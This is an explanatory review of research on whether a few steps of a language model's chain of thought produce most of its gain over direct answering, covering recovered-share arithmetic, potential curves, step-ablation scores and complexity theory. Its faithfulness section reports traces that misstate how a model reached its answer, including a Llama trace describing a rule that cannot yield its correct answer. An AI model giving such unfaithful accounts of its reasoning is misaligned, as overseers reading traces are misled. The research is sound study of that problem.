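# Does a small part of the chain of thought produce most of its gain over direct answering?

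## What the gain from a chain of thought is, and what a small part of it could mean

A chain of thought, or trace, is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. In direct answering, the model starts its reply with the answer and writes no trace. On many problems that take several steps, such as sums, proofs and programs, the same model gets more questions right with a trace than without.

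Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 by putting worked examples, with their reasoning, before the question. Simply asking a model to include its reasoning also works. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this request is enough to make the model start by breaking the problem down, and ordinary next-word prediction produces the rest. Each step is then small enough to need little reasoning of its own.

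Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, write direct answering and chain of thought as formulas. In direct answering, the model draws an answer y from p(y | x), where x is the prompt. With a chain of thought, it first draws a trace r from p(r | x), and then an answer from p(y | r, x). The model is the same in both cases, so the trace can contribute only as text that the model processes before it draws the answer.

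Since 2024 developers have also trained models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long traces unprompted. Early examples of these reasoning models were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Many newer models are hybrids that let the user control the reasoning. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three forms of control: an on/off switch, a few levels of effort, and a numeric budget of tokens (words or pieces of words).

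### The gain and the recovered share

The gain is accuracy with the full trace minus accuracy with direct answering. If a model sees only part of its trace before it answers, some of the gain may remain, and the recovered share measures how much:

recovered share = (accuracy with the part − direct accuracy) / gain

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly when it answers directly, 80 with its full chain of thought, and 70 with only part of it. The full chain of thought gains 40 points and the part gains 30, so the recovered share is 75%.

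That 75% describes the whole set of questions, and different results on individual questions could produce it. Perhaps 30 questions needed only the opening of the trace and another ten needed every line. Or perhaps the part that was kept corrected 35 wrong answers but led the model to miss five questions it would have got right directly. Neither case implies that this part contains three quarters of the reasoning.

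### How large the gain is

For models without special training in reasoning, the gain can be modest even on hard questions. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, running each question 25 times per condition. Telling the model to think step by step raised average performance by 13.5% for Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11.7% for Sonnet 3.5. The 4.4% rise for GPT-4o-mini was not statistically significant. The averages don't show that Gemini Pro 1.5 did 17.2% worse when a question counted as correct only if all 25 answers were right, because step-by-step reasoning introduced occasional mistakes on questions it otherwise got right.

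The same report found little or no gain for reasoning models: 2.9% for o3-mini, 3.1% for o4-mini, and a loss of 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5. These models reason before answering whatever the prompt, so the experiment measured the effect of an extra instruction, not how much the models gain from their traces.

Switching the reasoning off is closer to the right test, and in 2026 it makes a large difference on some tasks. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, asked models to work out what a program would output, or what values its variables would hold partway through, without running it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.2% with reasoning "off", which for this model meant the provider's minimal setting, and 74.8% with high reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 8.6% to 63.8% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 6.3%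 to 39.4%.

How much a model gains from a chain of thought depends heavily on the task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives scores for one model, V4-Pro, in a non-thinking mode and at two levels of effort. The last two columns below are calculated from those scores, with the Max mode treated as the full trace.

| Test | Non-thinking | High | Max | Gain | Share recovered by High |
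|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex Shortlist (competition mathematics) | 9.2 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 81.0 | 94% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 63.5 | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 17.2 | 94% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 12.9 | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam questions) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 4.6 | 91% |

The gain on the mathematics tests is probably even larger than the table shows. DeepSeek's standard prompt for mathematics includes an instruction to reason step by step, so the non-thinking runs may well contain some written reasoning. The Max runs on mathematics also used a different prompt from the High runs, which makes the comparison between them slightly less reliable.

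### Where the recovered share breaks down

Calculating the recovered share requires a reliable measure of direct accuracy, which is hard to get for current models. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compares hybrid models with purely instruction-tuned ones and describes the "no_think" setting as a softened form of thinking. Token counts from Ning and colleagues support this. With thinking switched off, Qwen3.5-9B still wrote about 12,800 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. Even a short visible reply is weak evidence that a model answered directly. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) found that a Claude Sonnet model at low effort returned only a brief final answer to two AIME 2026 problems, while the provider billed 755 and 1,627 output tokens, most of them evidently hidden reasoning. Claude Fable 5 rejects requests to disable thinking, so nobody outside the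 company can measure its direct accuracy that way.

A baseline can also be suspiciously low. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 is 3% accurate when it must label a text "positive" or "negative" at once, and 79% accurate with a trace. Accuracy was 0% with stricter output formats, and the paper concludes that the model cannot function without its steps. But random guessing would score about 50% on a two-way choice, so something other than a lack of ability is probably lowering the score. A partial trace that scored 60% would recover 75% of the gain measured from 3%, but only 34% of the gain measured from chance.

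On some tasks the gain is close to zero, so the formula divides by a very small number. On GPQA Diamond, Ning and colleagues report 54.5% for Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on and 53.0% with it off, a gain of three questions out of 198. They also tried a prompt that lets the model decide how much to think. It used fewer tokens than full thinking and scored 63.1%, which gives a recovered share of more than 600%. An error of one point in the partial score would change that share by about 67 percentage points, compared with 2.5 in the worked example above, where the gain was 40 points. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found essentially identical results for Gemma4-31B with and without thinking on four character-level tasks that the model already does nearly perfectly, which leaves essentially no gain to divide by.

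The gain can also be negative. Zheng and colleagues gave 16 models a few pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule, and asked for the output of a new input. They used nine datasets, made of grids, number lists or invented languages, and average accuracy was higher with direct answering on all nine. The narrowest gap was 2.5 points, on the grid puzzles of ARC. The widest was on RAVEN, a set of symbol-matrix puzzles, where direct answering scored 17.3% and chain of thought 7.4%. A few individual models did better with chain of thought, such as GPT-4o-mini, which gained 6.4 points on one dataset.

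Part of the cause seems to be that a trace puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer. When Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets in that gap instead of reasoning, accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. The models were also poor at stating the rule. Most of the 16 models date from 2024, and long traces may do better. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% with long traces, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5% by answering directly and used less than a tenth as many tokens.

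The recovered share is meaningless when the gain is negative. On the RAVEN averages, for example, a partial trace that scored 20% would beat both the full trace and no trace, yet its recovered share would be −28%. A recovered share is therefore worth quoting only alongside the gain it came from, and only when that gain is well above the noise.

### Four meanings of "a small part"

The claim that a small part of the trace produces most of the gain can refer to at least four experiments.

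One way to select a small part of a chain of thought is to keep only a prefix, the beginning of the trace up to some cut. For example, a study might keep the first 20% of every trace and discard the rest.

A small part could also mean a fixed number of tokens. But 500 tokens is half of a 1,000-token trace and only a fortieth of a 20,000-token one. Models tend to write more on harder problems, so a fixed limit removes the largest share of the trace where the gain is likely to be largest.

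A researcher can also pick out a subset of steps, wherever in the trace they fall. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counts a step as consequential if it durably changes the value of the trace, roughly its chance of success, by at least 0.1. Traces on the hard AIME problems almost always contained at least one such step, while traces on easier mathematics sets contained one less often. The researcher picks these steps from a finished trace, and the model may have needed the other steps to reach them.

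The last possibility is that the model writes a new, shorter trace, as in DeepSeek's High mode, instead of having part of an existing one removed. The High column in the table shows that the share of the gain recovered this way varies widely across tasks even for one pair of settings, with 98% on HMMT and 9% on factual recall. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports a more unusual case, in which the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B was altered once, just before it began its reply. The model then averaged 85% over 25 tasks, compared with 69% for chain of thought and 46% for direct answering, while writing a tenth as many tokens as it did with chain of thought. That is 170% of the gain, but it does not show that a tenth of the original trace would have been enough. The method also builds the alteration for each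 question from internal states already sorted by whether they lead to the correct answer, so the model could not reach 85% this way on questions whose answers nobody knows.

An invented example shows why the four can give different answers. Suppose a trace has ten sentences. The first seven set out the numbers in a word problem, the eighth does the multiplication, and the last two check it. Keeping the first 70% may recover none of the gain, while keeping only the eighth sentence may recover all of it, and a newly written short trace could contain little else. In another trace, the second sentence might contain the decisive idea, and the next eight might carry out a long calculation that the model cannot do without writing it down. The second sentence is still the most important step, but a model that has to answer right after it will fail.

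The result also depends on what happens after the researcher cuts the trace. In early answering, the model must answer at once from the prefix. In continued sampling, the model goes on reasoning freely from the prefix, and the researcher repeats this many times to see how often it ends up right. Only early answering fits the formula for the recovered share. Under continued sampling, an empty prefix already scores, on average, the accuracy of the full trace, because the model writes a new one, so the formula would give a recovered share of 100% for no text. Continued sampling instead measures how much the prefix has raised or lowered a particular attempt's chance of success.

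### Why the question bears on faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace accurately represents the process that produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful even when the answer is correct. In one puzzle from Zheng and colleagues, the hidden rule was to return every number after the first zero in a list. Llama-3.1-405B described a muddled rule about comparing neighbouring numbers and wrote a program for it that would have returned the wrong list. It then gave the correct list as its answer, so the answer can hardly have come from the rule it described.

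A trace can be unfaithful because it is post-hoc reasoning, which is text written after the model has already settled on its answer. Nobody can directly observe whether a trace matches the process behind the answer, so the hope is to infer this from how accuracy changes when the trace is cut, which is easy to measure with access to the model. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used early answering to look for post-hoc reasoning, though they counted how often the model kept the answer it gave with the complete trace, not how often it was right. If the answer stops changing after a few sentences, the rest of the trace appears to have no effect on it, and a person who reads that part to check on the model may be reading the wrong text. If accuracy collapses whenever text is removed, the model appears to depend on that text, and it becomes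 more tempting to believe what the text says.

Some researchers read the evidence as showing that a few steps produce most of the gain and the rest of a typical trace adds little. Others think the gain needs most of the text, at least on problems hard enough for the gain to be large. A third group argues that neither finding settles whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the model's computation, because a model can depend on an incorrect description and may not need a correct one.

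## The view that a few steps produce most of the gain

A hard problem often becomes easy once a person sees the right idea. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a problem from the 1989 AIME. The problem looks hard until one notices that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 equals (n² + 3n + 1)². For n = 28, this means that 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 is 869², and only routine arithmetic remains. If language models solve problems in the same way, a trace of several thousand words might contain one or two such ideas, surrounded by set-up, calculation, dead ends and checking. The few sentences containing those ideas would then produce most of the gain.

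Researchers have looked for the sentences that produce most of the gain by tracking a model's chance of success as the trace grows, and by altering, replacing or deleting one sentence at a time. Most of the experiments find that some sentences matter far more than others, but the results often conflict on which ones.

### How the chance of success changes along a trace

Bachmann and colleagues, who work at Apple, measure the potential of a trace. This is the probability that the model ends up with the correct answer if it goes on reasoning from a given prefix:

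potential of prefix c on prompt x = P(y = y* | x, c)

Here y* is the correct answer, and y is the answer the model reaches when it continues from c. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation, so Bachmann and colleagues estimate the potential by sampling 128 continuations from each cut. If 32 of them end correctly, the potential at that point is estimated at 25%. Each prefix and its continuation share a limit of 32,000 tokens, so a later cut does not give the model more tokens in total. They repeat this at 20 points along the trace to produce a curve of the potential.

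The curve rises where the text between two cuts gets the model past a point where many of its other attempts fail. A flat stretch means the model could reliably have produced the text there anyway, though it may still need to write it out.

The paper proves that among traces that end correctly, the potential never falls on average as the trace grows. To see why, suppose a model has a 50% chance of success and is about to write one of two equally likely sentences. Its chance is 80% after sentence A and 20% after sentence B. Of the attempts that eventually succeed, 80% went through A and 20% through B, so their average potential after the sentence is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, up from 50%.

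The general proof uses the same idea. Let f be the potential now, and let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of a particular next token in correct and incorrect attempts. The token's overall probability is q = f·p₁ + (1 − f)·p₀, and by Bayes' rule the potential after it is f·p₁/q. The average of this over correct attempts is f·Σ(p₁²/q). The sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the average is at least f.

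Bachmann and colleagues connect this result to the intuition that a trace accumulates evidence. In the example, however, the average over all attempts stays at 50%. The average over the remaining attempts rises to 68% only because the failed attempts have dropped out, and it would rise even if the choice between A and B were pure luck. The shape of individual curves is more informative.

To describe those shapes, they generated 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. They kept the traces that ended correctly, on problems that the model did not always solve. The table gives the share of these traces that met each of four conditions:

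- **Sharp rise:** the potential went up by at least 40 points from one cut to the next, not counting the very end of the trace.
- **Nearly monotonic:** it never fell by more than 10 points between neighbouring cuts.
- **Large drop:** it fell by at least 30 points, not necessarily all at once.
- **Late spike:** it was still below 5% just before the end.

| Model | Sharp rise | Nearly monotonic | Large drop | Late spike |
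|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 45% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 42% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 15% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 17% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning model) | 55% | 15% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Between 36% and 62% of correct traces contained a stretch, about a twentieth of the trace, that raised the chance of success by at least 40 percentage points. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that "most of the difficulty is concentrated in a few key steps", much as it is for people.

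That claim is somewhat stronger than the table supports, because for four of the six models, most correct traces had no sharp rise. Sharp rises were also less common on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems, with rates of 19% to 30%. This may be partly because a trace that starts with a 70% chance of success cannot rise by 40 points unless it falls first.

Some of the sharp rises in the chance of success only reverse earlier drops. In one trace, Qwen2.5-7B had to optimise the dimensions of a box. It set the problem up well, then tried a standard inequality that gives too loose a bound here, which sharply lowered its chance of success. That chance recovered when the model found that two of the dimensions must be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. Both steps look like real insights, but they raised the chance of success partly because the attempt with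 the inequality had lowered it.

The last rise in the same trace came from simple arithmetic that the model usually gets wrong, even though it reliably does the harder arithmetic just before it. On another problem, the potential hardly moved while the model derived a system of two equations and solved for the first unknown, then jumped when the model substituted that value to find the second. Some decisive steps are therefore ideas, while others are just steps that a particular model often gets wrong.

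Late spikes in the chance of a correct answer are mostly lucky guesses. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B generated a long trace that never improved its chances, then gave the correct answer, 80, with a note that the number did not follow from its reasoning. A small part at the end of such a trace does produce the success, but it would be misleading to call that part the important reasoning.

Bachmann and colleagues also tried to build traces without the unhelpful text. At each point they sampled several candidate continuations, kept the one with the highest potential, and continued from it. The resulting traces were concise, and almost every part raised the chance of success. This suggests that the models don't need much of the text they usually produce. But choosing the best candidate requires knowing the correct answer, so the method can't shorten the reasoning on problems whose answers aren't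 already known.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for a sharp turning point. It measured models' confidence in their own answers after each reasoning step, across several families of reasoning models. The models typically moved from changing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ended. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance. But even in the best case, 45% of the trace came before the stopping point, and the step at which an answer becomes stable may not be the one that made it possible.

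### Help from a stronger model's trace

If a problem's difficulty lies in a few ideas, a weaker model should do better when given those ideas. Bachmann and colleagues tested this on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model. They gave it the opening of a trace from either the much larger Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from a different developer, and let it finish the problem on its own. Accuracy rose quickly as the small model received more of either model's trace, and with as little as 20% it solved problems it had previously failed. The traces from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family, helped more.

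This is good evidence that the content of a trace matters. Qwen3-0.6B could already write traces of any length, so extra time to compute can't explain the improvement. The improvement came from something in the stronger model's text that Qwen3-0.6B's own traces lacked.

The recovered share applies to a model's own trace, so the result doesn't show that 20% of the trace gives most of the gain. Suppose a weak model gets 2% of problems right directly, 10% with its own trace, and 30% after reading the opening of a stronger model's trace. The formula would then give a recovered share of 350%, which doesn't measure how much the first fifth of the weak model's own trace contributes. In the experiment, the small model also kept reasoning after the borrowed text, whereas the formula only fits early answering.

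In a second version of the experiment, Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B partial solutions by Qwen3-235B, and again 20% of a solution was enough for a clear improvement. This version has a further problem, because the solutions came from the clean summary that Qwen3-235B writes after it has finished thinking. The first fifth of a summary can contain a result that took most of the thinking to find.

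### Altering one sentence at a time

The potential measures how well an attempt is going, but not whether the model uses a particular sentence when it answers. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed the True-Thinking Score to measure the latter in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* A 2026 revision of the paper adds newer and much larger models.

The score treats each sentence as a step and uses early answering. Zhao and colleagues cut the trace just after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. They then alter the step and record the probability again. If the step contains numbers, they shift each by a random amount of up to three. If it contains none, they delete the step. They make this comparison once with the earlier sentences intact, and once after shifting the numbers in those sentences too:

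necessity effect = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency effect = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

Suppose a trace works out a total of 180 and then repeats, "So the total is 180." With the earlier steps intact, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90, and changing the repeated total to 182 lowers this only to 0.86, so the necessity effect is 0.04. With the earlier numbers altered, the probability is 0.50 if the sentence still gives 180 and 0.10 if it does not, so the sufficiency effect is 0.40. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.22. Changing only this sentence would have shown almost no effect, because the model could still read the total from the earlier steps. The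 formula uses absolute values because a mistaken step that misleads the model is still one it uses.

The scores are extremely uneven. For a 7B Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7. The average was around 0.03. These thresholds imply that the top 6.4% of steps contribute at least 0.028 to that average, which is nearly all of it. This may be the best single number in favour of the view that a few steps produce most of the gain.

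Larger models gave less extreme results on MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it barely affects the answer, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. About 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters, were decorative, compared with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one trace, the model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, then wrote "Wait", recalculated the length more precisely, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005.

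If a third of Kimi-K2.6's steps are decorative, that still leaves two thirds that matter, so the result is far from showing that only a few steps do. There is also reason to doubt that every low-scoring step is useless.

A shifted number in a sensible passage can look like a slip, and a capable model may silently correct it. The low score would then show that the model is robust to typing errors. Shifting the numbers in the earlier steps also leaves the method and the explanations in place, and the model may still use them. On CommonsenseQA, a test with few numbers, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the steps instead, for example by changing "bookstores" to "train stations". The scores were just as uneven there, so the way they altered numbers can't fully explain the unevenness.

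A bigger problem is that the model must answer immediately. Early in a trace, it may be unable to do so with or without a good plan, so the plan can score close to zero even if every later step depends on it. Later steps did score higher on average, as this explanation predicts. Zhao and colleagues say that the score is approximate and may miss some causal pathways.

They also checked whether the score corresponds to anything inside the model. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the activations at an altered step that the model had been ignoring. If this makes the model use the step, its error should now make the answer wrong. On problems from AMC, another mathematics competition, this happened in 55% of cases for the distilled Qwen model at the most effective layer, compared with 4% for a random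 change of the same size. For a distilled Llama model, the figure was only 17.6%, and increasing the model's attention to the step worked better.

The pruning test comes closest to measuring how much of a trace a model needs. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, deleted some of them, and asked the model to answer from the rest. Deleting the lowest-scoring half largely preserved accuracy on MATH, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so the ranking does help identify the steps the model needs.

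But half of the steps is still a large part of the chain. If the 6.4% figure for the small Qwen model were a good guide, deleting 90% of the steps should do little harm, yet accuracy had already fallen somewhat when 70% were deleted. Calculating how much of the gain the remaining steps recover would also require the model's accuracy when it answers the same problems directly, because a model that can solve most of them without a chain of thought will keep most of its accuracy whichever steps are deleted.

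Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces from which they had removed the lower-scoring half. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average trace shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is the length of the new traces relative to the old ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and traces became a fifth shorter. A model can evidently learn to write less without losing accuracy, at least on problems of this difficulty.

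### Plans and changes of direction

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tests plans more fairly by letting the model continue reasoning instead of forcing it to answer.

For each sentence, the researchers had a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continue the chain of thought 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something new in its place. They discarded replacements that meant roughly the same as the original, then compared the final answers from the two sets using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A sentence has high counterfactual importance if replacing it with something different in meaning changes which answers the model reaches.

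One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which wrongly gives 20, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Over sentences 6 to 12, the model's chance of reaching the correct answer steadily fell. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. The model got 419,430 and from that worked out the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer straight after sentence 13 would not have shown how important that sentence was.

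Two further measures look inside the model, at its attention heads, the components that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token:

- **Receiver heads** are attention heads that focus on a small number of earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues score a sentence by how much attention these heads pay to it from later in the trace.
- **Attention suppression** blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. It is meant to show which sentences depend directly on which others.

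Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, had the highest counterfactual importance. The receiver heads also attended strongly to these two types and to self-checks, but only weakly to calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues forced immediate answers instead, calculations had the largest effect. These results are compatible because a plan can determine which calculation the model does, while the calculation supplies the number. Claims about which steps matter therefore depend on the test used.

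The study supports the idea that a few choices can redirect a trace, but it provides less evidence about how small the important part is. Plans (15.5%) and expressions of uncertainty (14%) together made up nearly 30% of the sentences. The data were 20 traces on ten problems, chosen because the model solved them 25% to 75% of the time, the range in which a single sentence has the best chance of changing the outcome. The measures also agreed only modestly. Counterfactual importance correlated with attention suppression at about 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together, and the receiver-head scores correlated with a sentence's effect on later sentences at about 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the measures are noisy and capture partly different things.

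They also warn that their analysis does not fully handle overdetermined answers, where several steps each suffice to support the answer, so removing any one changes nothing. A sentence can then look unimportant only because another would have supported the same answer.

A later comparison raises doubts about attention suppression in particular. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, turned 1,260 traces into graphs that show which statements build on which earlier ones, for instance by drawing conclusions from them or correcting them. They then tested whether the suppression scores could predict these links in traces by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on AIME problems. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each statement to the ones nearest to it.

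The measure may mostly pick up distance, or the model's computation may not follow the argument that a reader sees in the text. We can't tell from the graphs which explanation is right, partly because the graphs contain errors. Gemini models drew most of them automatically, and the best model scored 0.646 out of 1 for links when Lee and colleagues compared its work with human annotation. The comparison with the graphs also tested only attention suppression, so it doesn't apply to the resampling results.

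The same graphs do offer some support for the view that much of a trace is dispensable. Among the reasoning models, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. Many of the unused errors were in approaches that the model later abandoned. But a failed approach may prompt a model to try a better one, and a graph of which steps build on which would not necessarily show that.

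### Deleting one sentence at a time

The simplest test is to delete a sentence and see whether the answer changes. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) applies this test to four models on MATH-500. At every difficulty level, more than 90% of steps could be deleted, one at a time, without changing the answer a judge gave from the remaining text. The paper describes the rare exceptions as key insights. They appeared sporadically at intermediate levels rather than being concentrated among the hardest problems.

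The experiment restored each deleted step before removing the next, so these figures don't directly prove that fewer than 10% of the steps produce the gain. If a trace derives the same result twice, either derivation can be deleted without changing the answer. A test of single deletions will therefore count both as redundant, even though deleting both may make the answer wrong.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* adds a test that helps with this problem. The study tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. It calls a model's reasoning rigid if changing the steps doesn't change the answer. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead the model back to the same answer when shown alone. The table shows six of the models.

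| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.4's results on reviews are what one would expect when an answer has more support than it needs. If a review calls a film "very, very slow", the model can write five sentences that all point to a negative verdict, and any one of them is enough. The review also remains in the model's context throughout.

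The paper rejects this explanation, but its argument reverses an inequality. It argues that if a model had k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step could disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity could be at most 1/k. It concludes that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd for a choice between two labels. That bound implies at most 1,000 routes, and there could be as few as two. If two sentences each suffice for the answer, deleting either one changes nothing, so necessity is zero.

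An experiment in the same paper supports the explanation the paper rejects. The researchers wrote reviews with either a single clear cue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Individual sentences mattered more when the answer was less obvious. For Claude Opus, deleting a sentence changed the answer 3% of the time with a single cue and 35% of the time with conflicting cues. The corresponding figures were 8% and 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 18% and 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* similarly found that when the prompt contained a hint about the answer, most traces had no consequential step, and even the steps that mentioned the hint were not consequential.

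Kimi-K2.5's results on GSM8K look like even stronger support for the view that a small part is enough, but they don't show that a few special steps produce the gain. The model got 2% right with direct answering and 96% with a trace, a gain of 94 points. A single sentence from the trace was enough to restore its answer about 91% of the time, but almost any sentence worked. A sentence that merely restates the question can't contain the solution, so its content is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The model may have done the remaining work itself once it saw some reasoning, or the 2% may badly understate what it can do without a trace. The paper calls this pattern scaffolding, meaning that the trace helps but its individual steps are interchangeable.

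At the other extreme, the paper presents o4-mini as needing nearly every step, and attributes this to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. That would be strong evidence against the idea that a few steps are enough, but the results on film reviews are hard to believe. When o4-mini saw one sentence, it matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while guessing would match it about half the time, so the model was probably failing to give a usable answer. OpenAI also does not show users o4-mini's raw trace, so the deleted sentences must have come from the explanation in its visible reply.

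DeepSeek-R1's results are more plausible, but they conflict with those in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. Deleting one sentence changed the answer in 91% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-32B on GSM8K, but in fewer than 10% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and a distilled version of it on MATH-500, which is generally harder. The two studies used different methods to divide traces into steps and to obtain the final answer, and either difference could have a large effect. Deletion tests can therefore make almost every step look necessary or almost every step look redundant, even within one family of models.

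## The view that the gain needs most of the reasoning

Researchers who think the gain needs most of the trace have in mind problems that depend on many steps rather than one idea. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone rearranges them a hundred times. To know where each cup ends up, a person has to follow all hundred moves, and losing track once makes the rest useless. If a language model writes down the order of the cups after each move, no small part of that trace is much use on its own. These researchers can also point to mathematical results on why a model has to write the steps down at all.

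### Why a transformer writes its steps down

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a longer prompt lets the model do more operations in parallel, but not more one after another. Writing out tokens does allow more successive operations, because the model feeds each token back in at the bottom layer and can build on it in the next pass.

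Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if a circuit of T logic gates can solve a problem, so can a transformer of fixed depth that first writes roughly T tokens. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. To work out "(NOT a) AND b" for a = 0 and b = 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT, then reads that 1 and b and writes 1 as the answer.

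Very short traces add almost nothing in this theory. Ten binary tokens can take only 1,024 forms, so a parallel computation could try all of them at once and keep the consistent one. The same method works whenever the trace grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) likewise found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a logarithmic number of steps extends a transformer's abilities only slightly, and they knew of no concrete problem where it would help. With a number of steps proportional to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

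On inherently serial problems, then, the number of written steps has to grow with the size of the problem. But the theorems assume that the number of layers stays constant while the input grows without limit, and that the model's arithmetic has limited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. The claim that some problems are out of reach without a chain of thought depends on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. Finally, a model solves a problem in the theorems' sense only if it gets every input right, so a model that fails this standard might still answer nearly every question correctly.

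*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to average accuracy. Its main test case resembles the cups problem but allows only 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements. As the sequence of moves gets longer, the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach falls to 1 in 60, which is chance. The researchers also trained small transformers to write the result after every move. These transformers were always right on sequences of up to 128 moves, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the trace.

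Without a trace, a two-layer model could follow about the first 8 moves, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110, so the limit is real but not always low. When He and colleagues trained models to write only every second result, or fewer, accuracy stayed at chance. In theory, the model shouldn't need to write every step, because a four-layer model that can follow 30 moves in one pass should be able to combine two. The training probably failed to teach it to do so.

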